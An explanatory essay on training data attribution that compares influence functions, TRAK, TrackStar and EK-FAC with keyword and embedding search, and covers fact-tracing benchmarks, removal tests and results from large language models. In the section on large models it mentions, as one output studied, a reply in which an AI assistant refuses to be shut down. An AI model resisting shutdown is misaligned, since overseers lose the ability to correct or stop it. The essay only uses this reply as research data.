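# Causal influence and stylistic resemblance in training data attribution

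## What it means to cause an output and what it means to resemble it

Training data attribution scores a model's training documents, images or songs by how responsible each one is for something the model produced. Developers use these scores to find mislabelled or harmful data, researchers use them to study how models pick up facts, and some proposals for paying writers, artists and musicians depend on them. The field's central tool, the influence function, comes from robust statistics, which studies how far a few observations can shift an estimate. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning. An alternative from search technology needs much less computation and looks for training items that resemble the output. The two approaches often return different items, and which is better depends on what the person asking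 wants to know.

Suppose a language model writes this:

> The Moon is 3,475 kilometres across. Set it down on Australia, and Perth and Brisbane would just peep out on either side.

For any document in the model's training data, one might ask whether training on it changed the output, whether it contains the same information as the output, and whether it matches the output in style.

An astronomy table that lists the Moon's diameter contains the passage's information but is written in a completely different style. A children's book about Jupiter, with short sentences and everyday comparisons, matches the style but doesn't mention the Moon. These similarities don't show whether either document changed the model. If ten thousand other pages give the Moon's diameter, a model trained without the table would probably produce the same figure. A chart of distances between Australian cities contains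 no astronomy and almost no prose, but it might be the one document that led the model to use its comparison instead of another. Testing for that influence requires comparing a model trained with the chart to one trained without it, whereas information and style can be checked by comparing two texts.

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* that two research communities use the word "attribution" differently. People who work on citations look for sources that corroborate an output, while people who work on training data look for sources that contributed to it. In the paper's running example, a user asks for the Moon's diameter and the model answers "3,475 kilometers". A source corroborates the answer if it contains the same words, a paraphrase of them, or text from which the answer follows. None of these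 tests involves the model, so the corroborating sources would be the same if a different model gave the same answer. A source contributes if a model trained without it would behave differently.

Removing a source from the training data can change an output's probability or its meaning. Existing methods mostly measure the change in the model's loss, which rises as the model gives lower probability to a text. Worledge and colleagues propose measuring changes in meaning too. By their criterion, a source contributed to the answer if removing it changes the answer to "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if the answer becomes "3,475,000 meters", which has the same meaning as the original, regardless of the change in loss.

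Their scheme does not consider style. A document by the same author on another subject does not corroborate the output, and it may or may not have contributed to it. Such a document can be found with stylometry, the measurement of writing style, which is mostly used to identify authors.

### The leave-one-out effect

The simplest way to learn whether a document changed an output is to retrain the model without that document. The leave-one-out effect is the resulting change in the output, usually measured as the change in the model's loss on that output. Scoring all n training documents this way takes n extra training runs, which is impractical for a large model.

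Another difficulty is that two training runs on identical data produce somewhat different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Data Attribution* that with modern datasets, a model trained without one item is often indistinguishable from the original, even after averaging over several runs. Experimenters therefore tend to remove a larger unit, such as the few hundred highest-scoring documents or everything by one artist.

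### From leave-one-out to the influence function

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect from a single trained model. It does this by giving a document a weight that can vary smoothly, rather than treating the document as either present or absent.

Training adjusts the parameters θ (the numbers inside the model) to minimize the average loss over the n documents. Each document has weight 1/n in that average. Adding a small amount ε to the weight of one document z shifts the best parameters slightly. Setting ε to −1/n would remove z from the average.

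The size of the shift follows from what holds at a minimum. The gradient of the loss on an example, written ∇L, is the direction and size of the parameter change that would most quickly raise that loss. At the minimum the average gradient over all the documents is zero: their pulls on the parameters cancel. Extra weight on z adds a pull of ε∇L(z), and the parameters have to move until the pulls cancel again. How far they move depends on the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A move of Δθ changes the average gradient by about H·Δθ, so the balance returns when

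H·Δθ + ε∇L(z) = 0, which gives Δθ = −ε·H⁻¹·∇L(z).

Where the loss curves sharply, a tiny move is enough. Where it is nearly flat, the parameters travel a long way.

What remains is the effect of this move on the output. To a first approximation, the loss on the output changes by the product of its own gradient and Δθ. With ε = −1/n, the estimated effect of removing z is

change in the output's loss ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(output)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z).

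A positive value means that removing z would make the output less probable, so z had helped to bring it about.

Koh and Liang checked the estimate on handwritten digits. They took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified test image and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. The model was a logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss has a single minimum that training can reach. The derivation relies on both properties, which large neural networks usually lack.

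H is also very large. It has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, so for a network with 100 million parameters it would have 10¹⁶ entries. Practical methods replace H with something smaller, and the most drastic drop it, which leaves gradient similarity. This method compares the gradients of a training item and the output and ignores curvature. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the special case of the influence function in which H is the identity matrix.

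Gradient similarity also has its own rationale, which Deng and colleagues set out. Each time plain gradient descent takes a step on z, the parameters move against ∇L(z), and the loss on the output falls roughly in proportion to ∇L(output)ᵀ·∇L(z). Summing these products over training estimates how much the steps on z changed the loss on the output. The sum is causal in a sense, but it differs from the leave-one-out effect because it doesn't account for other documents that might have led the model to the same result if z had been missing.

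### BM25 and embedding similarity

BM25 is a keyword-search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework* (Robertson and Zaragoza, 2009) derives it from a probabilistic model of relevance. In attribution work, the query is the output, or the prompt and output together, and the collection searched is the training documents.

Each shared word adds to a document's score, and rare words add more. In a collection of a million documents, a word that occurs in 100 of them has a weight of about 9.2 in a common version of the formula, while a word that occurs in half of them has a weight of about 0.7. For the passage about the Moon, "Brisbane" and "3,475" would contribute far more than "the" or "side". Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, so at typical settings, ten occurrences in a document of average length count for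 about twice as much as one. The formula also lowers the scores of long documents, because they contain more of every word by chance, and it does not take word order into account.

Embedding similarity can detect resemblance between texts that share no words. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and two texts count as similar if their embeddings are close. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The meaning of "similar" depends on the embedding model and how it was trained, since one model may group texts by subject and another by author.

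Neither BM25 nor an outside embedding model uses the model under study, so their rankings would be the same if the model had never trained on the top document, or if a person had written the output. Deng and colleagues therefore describe such retrieval scores as measures of correlation, and say that similarity methods that ignore the model are not, strictly speaking, data attribution. Resemblance can still be good evidence of causation. A training document that shares a long, peculiar sentence with an output is very probably one of its causes. But the keyword score shows only that the sentences match, and inferring a cause from that match requires background knowledge about how models learn.

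### A case where the rankings reverse

A model with two parameters is enough to show how resemblance and influence come apart. In linear regression the prediction is θᵀx, a weighted sum of an example's features x. Take the loss to be half the squared error. Its gradient is then −e·x, where e is the example's error, meaning its true value minus the prediction. The Hessian is the average of xxᵀ over the training data. Putting these into the derivation above, and following the prediction itself instead of its loss, one finds that a training point (x, e) contributed approximately

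(1/n) · (x_testᵀ · H⁻¹ · x) · e

to the prediction at the test point.

Call the two features style and content. Let them be uncorrelated, with a mean square of 1 for style and 0.01 for content, so that style varies a great deal across the training data and content hardly at all. H then has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and its inverse has 1 and 100. The test point is (1, 0.2). Here are three training points, with influence in units of 1/n:

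| Training point | Features (style, content) | Dot product with test point | Cosine with test point | Similarity reweighted by H⁻¹ | Error | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | (0, 0.2) | 0.04 | 0.20 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| C | (1, 0.2) | 1.04 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

A nearly matches the test point by both ordinary measures of similarity and B is not close by either, yet B has four times A's influence. With 1,000 training points, removing A would lower the prediction by about 0.001, and removing B would lower it by about 0.004. B has more influence because few other points contain much information about content, so the content parameter moves further when B is removed. Many points contain information about style, so the style parameter changes little when A is removed. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian similarly, as a measure of the other training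 points' "resistance" to a removal.

Training example C is identical to the test point, so any search by resemblance would rank it first, but it has no influence. The fitted model already predicts C exactly, so the gradient of C's loss is zero, and removing C from the training set doesn't change the fitted parameters.

Gradient similarity gets C right but A and B wrong. Without H⁻¹, A scores 1 and B scores 0.04, which is the order the dot product also gives them. So a score can use the model's gradients and still rank documents much as a similarity search would.

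Influence is a similarity between the test point and the training point, reweighted by curvature and multiplied by an error. Koh and Liang found the same structure in a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, and they removed the parts one at a time. Without the error term, the formula overstated the influence of many training images. Without the inverse Hessian, it made every training 7 look helpful for recognising a test 7 and every 1 look harmful, because pixel values are never negative. The full formula showed that many of the harmful images were 7s. For the classifier, one of them was so unlike the test image that training on it lowered the predicted probability that the test image was a 7.

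TRAK, a widely used method for neural networks, follows the same pattern. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) approximates the trained network by a linear model in its parameters, compresses the gradients by random projection, and averages over several trained models. The core of the score is again the product of the test example's gradient, an inverse matrix in place of H⁻¹, and the training example's gradient. This product is multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer on the training example, so a training example that the model predicts with certainty scores zero, like C.

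In the regression, C's score of zero is correct because the other points fix the line without it. In a large network, a score near zero may be wrong. The network can reach near-zero error on a document by memorising it, and the small error then gives the document a low score even when it was responsible for the output. Deng and colleagues cite this "low-loss penalty" among the known weaknesses of influence functions.

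Some implementations also weaken the role of the error. Sindlinger and colleagues, following earlier work on language models, scale every gradient to length 1 so that a few very large ones cannot dominate. In the regression example, this cancels the size of the error. B still scores higher than A (0.89 against 0.45), but even a tiny positive error would raise C's score to the maximum of 1. A normalised influence score is therefore closer to a similarity measure than the original formula is, though the model's curvature determines what counts as similar.

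Ordinary resemblance still matters. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows theoretically that, under mild conditions, if a test point has correlation α with a training point, the size of the training point's influence on it scales by α. A training point therefore has more influence on a test point that resembles it than on an unrelated one. This is compatible with the reversal above, because α multiplies the influence that the training point would have on a copy of itself, and that baseline differs from point to point. With equal errors, B's baseline is four times A's. Similarity is therefore a better guide to which outputs one document affects, where it is fairly reliable, than to which of many documents most affected one output.

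### How experiments score an attribution method

Since the leave-one-out effect is out of reach for big models, experiments rely on a few substitutes.

Removal and retraining is the most direct test of influence. The experimenter ranks the training data with each attribution method, deletes the top k items, trains a new model, and measures how much the output changes. For comparison, the experimenter also deletes the same number of items chosen at random or by keyword search. Park and colleagues ran this kind of test on CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions by giving matching pairs similar embeddings. For each of 100 target pairs, they deleted up to 400 training pairs, less than 0.5% of the data, and retrained, averaging over ten runs. Deleting the 400 pairs that TRAK ranked highest lowered the cosine similarity between the target image and its caption by 0.36, compared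 with 0.11 for deleting the 400 nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space.

One target, for example, showed giraffes, but its caption did not mention them. All the nearest neighbours shown for it were pictures of giraffes. The pairs that TRAK ranked highest had the phrase "a couple of animals" in their captions, and many had no giraffe. For another target, the nearest neighbour was a picture of a polar bear. It had a negative TRAK score, meaning that by TRAK's estimate it had made the match harder to learn.

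The experiment also tested a third method, TracIn, a form of gradient similarity. Deleting the pairs it chose had no significant effect, so choosing look-alikes worked better than a method with a causal derivation. Such a derivation doesn't guarantee that a method finds causes, which is why the removal test is needed. Removal can show that the deleted group mattered, but not that every member did, and it can miss the influence of a document that has close substitutes left in the data.

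Removing the top items checks only the head of a ranking. The linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues introduced, checks how well the scores as a whole predict what other training sets would produce. The procedure goes like this:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all the same size (half of the data, for instance).
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on the test example.
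3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the items in it. The sum is the method's prediction of that model's output.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the recorded outputs, then average over test examples.

A score of 1 means the method put the retrained models in exactly the right order, and 0 means its ordering was no better than chance. Park and colleagues find that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough for a stable score. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a version of TRAK built from 100 trained models scored 0.355, so even a method among the best available can order the retrained models quite imperfectly.

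Deng and colleagues list two reservations. First, a rank correlation ignores scale, so a method can score well while getting the size of every effect wrong. Second, adding up scores assumes that a group's effect is the sum of its members' effects, which is false when documents duplicate or reinforce one another. Computing the score also requires training hundreds of models, which is feasible for small image generators but rarely for large language models, so the score appears much more often in work on images.

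Precision at k, the share of a method's top k results that carry a particular label, is far easier to compute once someone has labelled the data. Sindlinger and colleagues use k = 10, so if four of the ten highest-scoring sentences contain the grammatical pattern under study, precision is 40%. The figure means little without a baseline, because a random ranking's average precision equals the share of all the data that carries the label.

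What high precision shows also depends on where the label comes from. If the label marks documents that state the same fact as the output, high precision shows that the method finds documents whose content supports the output. If a keyword defines the label, BM25 can reach perfect precision on documents from which the model learned nothing. Showing cause requires separate evidence that the labelled documents changed the model, such as a comparison with a second model trained without them. For influence scores in particular, Sindlinger and colleagues add that a training document may score highly for an output with some property because it shares a different feature that tends to occur alongside that property.

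## Tracing facts to training documents: keyword search against influence

Facts are a good test case for separating influence from support, because anyone can check whether a document states a given fact. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) built the first quantitative benchmark for what they call fact tracing, which means finding the training examples from which a language model learned a particular fact. BM25, a keyword search method, did better than the methods that had access to the model, and much of the later research is about why.

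They set out to teach a model new facts and record which examples contained them. They started from TREx, a collection of sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, each with a list of the facts it states. A fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Barack Obama", "born in" and "Hawaii". For each fact in a sentence, they hid the subject or the object and trained the model to fill the gap, producing about 1.56 million training examples. The test questions put the same facts into short template sentences, again with a gap. A training example counted as a true source only if its sentence stated the fact. A sentence saying that Obama was born in Honolulu did not count, because it only implied that he was born in Hawaii. Each question had 83 true sources on average, including repeats of the same sentence with different words hidden.

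The model was mT5-base, which had already trained on a large web corpus that included all of Wikipedia. Further training on the TREx examples (fine-tuning) raised the share of questions it could answer within three guesses from 24% to 47%. The main comparison used only questions that the model failed before fine-tuning and answered correctly afterwards.

Akyürek and colleagues compared BM25 with two methods that use the model. One was TracIn, which sums gradient similarity over several training checkpoints. The other treated the activations inside mT5 as embeddings and ranked examples by cosine similarity. BM25 searched the whole collection, but the other two were too slow for that, so they had to rank only a few hundred candidates per question: all the true sources, BM25's top 100 results, 100 examples with the same answer and 100 random ones.

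The main measure was mean reciprocal rank (MRR). A question scores 1 if the highest-ranked true source is first, 1/2 if it is second and 1/10 if it is tenth, and MRR is the average over questions. BM25 reached 0.78. After extensive tuning and on the easier task, TracIn reached 0.62, the embeddings 0.64, and the two combined 0.68.

This benchmark seems to measure support more than cause. TracIn scored 0.62 with gradients taken from mT5 before fine-tuning and 0.49 with gradients taken afterwards. Before fine-tuning, the model had not trained on any of the examples, so they could not have caused its behaviour, although it had seen much the same sentences in Wikipedia. Embeddings from the model's lowest layer, which is closest to the words, worked best. Akyürek and colleagues conclude that much of the embeddings' success came from similar wording.

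### Gradient saturation

Akyürek and colleagues partly attribute TracIn's failure to gradient saturation. Once a model is nearly certain of the right answer, its loss on the question can hardly fall further, and the question's gradient shrinks towards zero. If this happened before the first checkpoint that TracIn uses, TracIn has almost nothing left to measure. Scaling the gradients to length 1 doesn't help, because it only magnifies what is left of them, which may be mostly noise.

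In *Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, the first version of their paper, Akyürek, Xiong and colleagues (2022) argue that the fine-tuned model's gradients trace facts learned in fine-tuning much better than facts learned before it. Their evidence in that version was weak, because the MRR was almost the same for both, at 0.295 for facts learned in fine-tuning and 0.292 for earlier ones.

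The published version adds a test with invented facts, such as where "entity-3300" was written. The model answered none of these questions correctly before fine-tuning and 81% afterwards, so earlier training could not have caused saturation. TracIn now had a perfect MRR, compared with 0.88 for BM25, and 99.5% of its top ten results were true sources, compared with 52% for BM25. But the new test also made keyword matching harder, because each entity had four spellings, such as "4-entity" and "entity-IV", and the relations were paraphrased. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the reversal came from removing saturation and how much from the harder keyword matching.

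### How TrackStar works

These experiments traced facts from fine-tuning, but language models acquire much of their knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, extended the search to a whole pretraining corpus. They trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on English C4, a collection of web text with 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their method, TrackStar, scores every passage against a given output:

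1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the passage and on the output. For the largest model, each gradient has billions of entries.
2. Divide each entry by its typical size, which the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the parameters) already estimates during training. Otherwise a few parameters with unusually large gradients would dominate the comparison.
3. Compress each gradient to 65,536 numbers by random projection, which approximately preserves dot products. Each passage needs this treatment only once, and the stored result can serve any later query. For all of C4, the stored gradients take up 87 terabytes.
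4. Correct for curvature with a matrix R, built from products of the compressed gradients, which stands in for the Hessian.
5. Scale both results to length 1 and take their dot product.

In symbols, the method turns each text z into

G(z) = R^(−1/2) · P · (∇L(z) / √V),

where V holds the typical squared sizes of the entries and P is the random projection. The score is the cosine of the angle between G(passage) and G(output). Because each side carries R^(−1/2), the product has R⁻¹ in the middle, where the influence function has H⁻¹.

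Chang and colleagues found that with an ordinary R, many of the top results merely imitated the question's template. They therefore built R partly from the gradients of the test questions. This reduces the weight of whatever the questions have in common, such as the wording "is located in the following country", and leaves more weight on the particular fact. Scaling gradients to length 1 made a larger difference, raising MRR from 0.06 to 0.27 in a version with no other corrections. Without this scaling, long passages with large gradients rank highly for unrelated questions.

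### The tail-patch test

Chang and colleagues wanted to measure influence separately from support, but retraining an 8-billion-parameter model without each passage was infeasible. Instead, they used what they call a tail-patch step. They trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved document, using the pretraining settings, and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The tail-patch score is the average change over a method's top ten documents for each fact.

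The experiments traced 5,415 facts in two collections. One has 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences from TREx, with an average of 2.5 supporting sentences per fact. The other is C4 itself, where a second language model judged whether each retrieved passage supported the fact. In a manual check, 13% of the passages it accepted did not support the fact, and 11% of those it rejected did. Recall@10 here means the share of facts with at least one supporting document among the top ten. Gecko is an external embedding model, and "gradient cosine" is TrackStar without R.

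| Method | Wikipedia: MRR | Recall@10 | Tail-patch | C4: MRR | Recall@10 | Tail-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.773 | +0.41% | 0.687 | 0.845 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.794 | +0.31% | 0.636 | 0.826 | +0.54% |
| TRAK | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.02% | – | – | – |
| Gradient cosine | 0.300 | 0.413 | +0.71% | 0.252 | 0.393 | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.496 | +0.90% | 0.338 | 0.515 | +2.11% |

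BM25 was much better at finding documents that state the fact, but training on TrackStar's documents raised the fact's probability more than twice as much as training on BM25's. Even training on the annotated supporting sentences from Wikipedia raised it by only 0.52%. Chang and colleagues found the same pattern with two other wordings of the questions, and when they counted only the top document instead of the top ten.

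TRAK did poorly partly because it had so many candidates to search. With about 300 distractors per question, as in the 2022 benchmark, it had an MRR of 0.401. With 19.6 million candidates, it almost never found a supporting sentence. Chang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the factor 1 − p, which TRAK computes from a document's average probability. Computing it for each token separately, in an otherwise similar method, raised MRR from 0.001 to 0.122.

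### Why a supporting document may have little effect

BM25 scores high on retrieval because it matches rare words, and a sentence that states which country Carleton College is in will almost always contain "Carleton". Chang and colleagues also labelled some sentences as supporting a fact because both names occur in them, which favours word matching.

But a document can state a fact and still teach the model little about it. If the model already gives the right answer a high probability, training on the document can't raise it much. For TrackStar's documents, the average gain was 0.69% on facts that the model already answered correctly and 1.42% on facts that it got wrong. For BM25's documents, the gains were 0.30% and 0.66%. The fact may also be a few words in a long passage about other things, so that most of the training step goes into predicting the rest. BM25 gives long passages lower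 scores, but it doesn't account for how likely the model already is to give the right answer.

The test also suits TrackStar because its score is a corrected version of the gradient dot product, which approximates the effect of a single training step. But on C4, the documents retrieved by the dot product without scaling raised the probability by only 0.04%, although by this reasoning it should have done very well. Chang and colleagues were somewhat surprised that scaling helped, and suggest that it removes noise.

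### What the influential documents contain

Many of TrackStar's top documents are related to the fact but don't state it. For facts that occur between 100 and 1,000 times in C4, close to 40% of the top ten passages support the answer, and about another 40% match at least part of a name in the question or answer. For the statement that Lars Johansson speaks Swedish, the top passage was a genealogical note about a Lars Johan Larsson, born in 1849. For the statement that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was a biography of a political scientist called Alemayehu Mariam. In such cases, the model may have no information about the person and guess from the name.

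Other passages express the same relation between different entities. The top result for "Disneyland is named after Walt Disney" is about Gerlaw City being named after Robert Gerlaw. Some passages may just make an answer more common. Across all the facts, 62% of the top passages contain at least part of the answer, and when the model wrongly gave English as the language of *Présent*, one of the top passages repeated "this entry is only available in English" many times. The answer can also be inferred from some passages. For the fact that a man's native language was Dutch, one passage mentions that he was born in Amsterdam.

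Some results are noise, such as the top passage for Cadillac's origin in Detroit, which advertises a podcast about comics and films. The tail-patch scores are averages over many documents, so they don't show that a particular passage, such as the Gerlaw one, had any effect on the answer about Disneyland. A document could plausibly influence the model through names, relations and common answers, but a gradient score could also pick up these resemblances when the document made no difference.

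TrackStar's MRR rose with model size and the amount of training. Chang and colleagues infer that better models rely more on documents that state a fact. This is a reasonable reading, but the rise could also mean that TrackStar itself became more accurate as the models changed. At 8 billion parameters, the largest size they tried, TrackStar's documents still raised the probability more than the supporting sentences did.

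### Adding a document is different from never having had it

The tail-patch test measures something narrower than the leave-one-out effect. If a model learned a fact early in training from one document and has since memorised it, another step on that document would change almost nothing, yet without that document the model might never have learned the fact. Conversely, a new page about a fact that already appears on a thousand others might still raise its probability, although removing any one of the thousand would make no difference. In the Wikipedia test, the candidates were not the model's own training examples, so a positive score there shows only what the model would learn from a sentence if trained on it.

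A tail-patch step also trains on a single document, whereas in pretraining each document shared a step with about a thousand others.

On a much smaller scale, the effect of removing a document can be estimated from a single run. *Small edits, large models* (2026) applies TrackStar and MAGIC to 72 documents. MAGIC saves the state of the model and optimizer at every step of fine-tuning, then works backwards to estimate how the loss would have changed without a given document. Because MAGIC's scores depend on the order of the documents, the study repeats the procedure with five random orders for each set of questions.

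### What happens when the documents are removed

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) retrained models without the examples that each method retrieved. They used a smaller version of the 2022 benchmark, with 285 facts and ten supporting examples for each. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, BM25 put 87% of the supporting examples in its top 50, while LESS, a form of gradient similarity that adjusts for the optimizer, put only 4% there. Yet the model stated the facts less often when retrained without LESS's top ten examples (29% of the time) than without BM25's (39%). Two smaller models showed the same reversal.

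Jiao and colleagues also designed a test in which shared words would help less. They consistently replaced some answers in the training data with false ones, such as Italy with Canada, and looked for the examples behind the models' resulting false answers. In this test, gradient cosine found more of the sources than BM25 on all three models. But a source here is an example that helped teach the substitution, and it need not support the model's claim. For instance, one source for the claim that Pietro Ferrero died in Canada is a corrupted example saying that the cheese caciocavallo comes from there.

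Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, ran a more revealing removal test on the original benchmark. They took 50 facts with a total of 11,522 supporting examples. For each method, they removed the 11,522 examples it ranked highest and retrained a small mT5 model several times. Models retrained with nothing removed answered 86% of the 50 questions on average. In the table, EK-FAC is an approximation to the influence function for large networks, and "adjusted" refers to a change in the loss that the next paragraphs explain.

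| Examples removed | Share of supporting examples removed | Drop in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| All supporting examples | 100% | 9 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 |
| Gradient dot product | 8% | 7 |
| Gradient dot product, adjusted | 17% | 22 |
| TRAK | 13% | 8 |
| TRAK, adjusted | 24% | 40 |
| EK-FAC | 17% | 30 |
| EK-FAC, adjusted | 27% | 44 |

Removing every example that states the facts lowered the score by only 9 points, so most of the supposed true sources were not necessary for the answers. Akyürek and colleagues had raised this possibility in a footnote, suggesting that mT5 may have been close to the right answer before fine-tuning, in which case the new examples contributed little. Park and colleagues had also found in 2023 that removing the examples TRAK selected hurt performance more than removing those BM25 selected. In this replication with a single model, removing the examples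 selected by the published form of TRAK hurt performance less than removing BM25's, so the advantage doesn't extend to every method that uses gradients.

Much of the drop in accuracy came from removing examples that taught the model what kind of answer to give. Removing the examples that adjusted EK-FAC chose also lowered accuracy on other facts with the same relations by 15 points, while accuracy on facts with different relations changed by at most 4. This is better evidence than the Gerlaw passage that examples of a relation influence answers about it, because here the model was trained without them. The drop on the 50 chosen facts was about three times as large, so the method had also found something specific to those facts.

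The adjustment deals with the low-loss penalty, a form of saturation that affects the training document. For each token, the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. At p = 0.99, this factor makes the gradient a hundred times smaller, even if the token states the fact. Yu and colleagues switch to a loss based on the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), whose gradient points in the same direction but lacks the factor.

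They also tried this on invented functions, each with a fixed output, where the model's answer could only come from the documents that state the output. In the version without decoys, BM25 found all the right documents because every function had a unique name. The gradient dot product found on average 7% of them with the usual loss and 99% with the new loss, which is much stronger evidence for saturation than the 2022 experiments.

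## What influence scores pick out in large language models

A fact has an obvious supporting document, but much of what language models write, such as jokes, refusals and algebra, does not. Researchers who compute influence scores for such outputs have to read the highest-scoring documents and judge what they share with the output, which could be subject, wording, format or the skill needed to produce it.

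Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, were the first to apply influence functions to large language models. Working with the AI company Anthropic, they studied four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest models in earlier work on influence functions were image models with 300 million. The outputs they examined ranged from famous quotations and simple facts to code, arithmetic and a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. Many of the replies came from an assistant larger than any of the four models, so the scores show which training passages made such a reply more probable in a smaller model, not why the assistant gave it.

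### How EK-FAC approximates curvature

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which replaces the Hessian with something much smaller in three steps:

1. Ignore interactions between layers, so that each layer has its own block of the Hessian.
2. Split each block in two. In a layer with M inputs and P outputs, each token's gradient is the product of the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. If these two vary independently, an M × M matrix for the inputs and a P × P matrix for the output gradients are enough to describe the block. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that takes 2 million numbers instead of 10¹².
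3. Correct the result. The two small matrices define a set of directions in the space of the layer's parameters. Measuring the average squared gradient along each direction makes up for part of the error in step 2.

Grosse and colleagues applied this only to the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's parameters, and treated the rest of the network as fixed.

Grosse and colleagues checked the influence estimates against a proxy, because retraining would have taken too much computation. The proxy starts from the finished model, gives one passage extra weight and re-optimizes the parameters, with a penalty for moving far or changing the model's other outputs. EK-FAC predicted the result better than the gradient dot product did, in small networks and in the 810-million-parameter model. This validates EK-FAC only as an approximation to the proxy. They acknowledge that influence functions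 match actual retraining poorly in neural networks, and they leave open how well the proxy represents what happens in training.

### The top passages in small and large models

The top passages changed a great deal with the size of the model. These examples come from at or near the top of the rankings:

| Output | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| An AI assistant refuses to be shut down | News about a coalition government with "no right to continue existing" | A science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer asks why its crew must leave |
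| A worked answer to a sum about selling clips | A lawsuit over the clips on an elevator cable | An explanation of averages that adds up numbers of friends |
| Code for a binary search, with its variables renamed A, B, C and D | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C | A binary search written in Java |
| A spoof about Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada | A post about the band Nickelback, which the spoof mentions | A satire about Brexit on a Scottish island |

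In the smallest model, the top 20 passages for the shutdown reply all shared short strings of words with it, but few were related to its meaning. For simple facts, however, even the smallest model's top passages often contained the information needed. For famous quotations, the top 100 passages contained near-identical text in every model tested.

Sindlinger and colleagues' summary of these findings, that surface features drive influence scores, fairly describes the 810-million-parameter model but not the largest one, whose top passages often share few words with the output.

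It's less clear what the top passages do share with the output. For the Bieber spoof, the largest model's top 50 passages included political satire, fake news and parodies of public figures. These match the output in genre but mostly differ from it in subject. The model may have learned comic exaggeration from them, the format of a mock news report, or just a tone, but a list of top passages doesn't show which. The binary search comes closer to a controlled test because Grosse and colleagues renamed the variables to remove obvious clues, but any two binary searches still share loops and comparisons.

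Grosse and colleagues also filtered the examples they display. They excluded passages whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They don't know whether such passages are errors or real influences. If some are real, the filter makes the results look more thematic than they are.

In the 810-million-parameter model, EK-FAC's top passages clearly overlapped with the output in wording, while the top passages by gradient dot product had no noticeable relation to it. If EK-FAC is the better estimate, as the proxy test suggests, then shared words did play a part in how training affected the small model's outputs.

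In the eight cases plotted for the largest model, no single training passage had an estimated effect large enough to multiply the output's probability by e (about 2.7). In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the output.

### Word order and translation

Grosse and colleagues also wrote their own training sentences and estimated how much each would raise the probability of a given output. One output was the invented fact that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. Rewording the fact made little difference as long as the name came last. When the name came first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", the influence dropped sharply. Deleting the office and the country from this reversed sentence had essentially no effect, so the remaining influence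 came from the name alone.

The two sentences state the same fact and would support the output equally well. BM25 would also give them the same score, because it ignores word order. So influence scores can differ even when support and keyword overlap are the same.

The same thing happened with translations. For an English text followed by its Mandarin translation, most of the 100 most influential passages also had the English first. Swapping the order of the sentences in one of them lowered its influence from 0.116 to 0.030, not far above the 0.020 of the Mandarin text alone.

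Grosse and colleagues suggest that a model uses its lower layers to process a name that appeared earlier in the text and its upper layers to predict a name that comes next, so learning to do one does little to improve the other. But influence functions only estimate the effects of small changes around the finished model, so a long training run might still teach a model to use a fact in both directions.

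Grosse and colleagues also tested influence across languages. They took the ten most influential English passages for the shutdown reply and for a simple statement about water, translated the two outputs into Korean and Turkish, and measured the influence of the same English passages on the translations. This influence was negligible in the smallest model and grew with model size. Since the translations share almost no words with the English passages, this is good evidence that influence in larger models can depend on content. The translated shutdown dialogue did keep the format of its English speaker labels, but the statement about water showed the same trend.

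### Choosing candidates by shared words

Calculating a gradient for every training passage takes about as much compute as pretraining the model again. To avoid this, Grosse and colleagues tried filtering the passages by keyword first. They used TF-IDF, a family of keyword formulas that includes BM25, and calculated influence only for the 10,000 passages that best matched the output.

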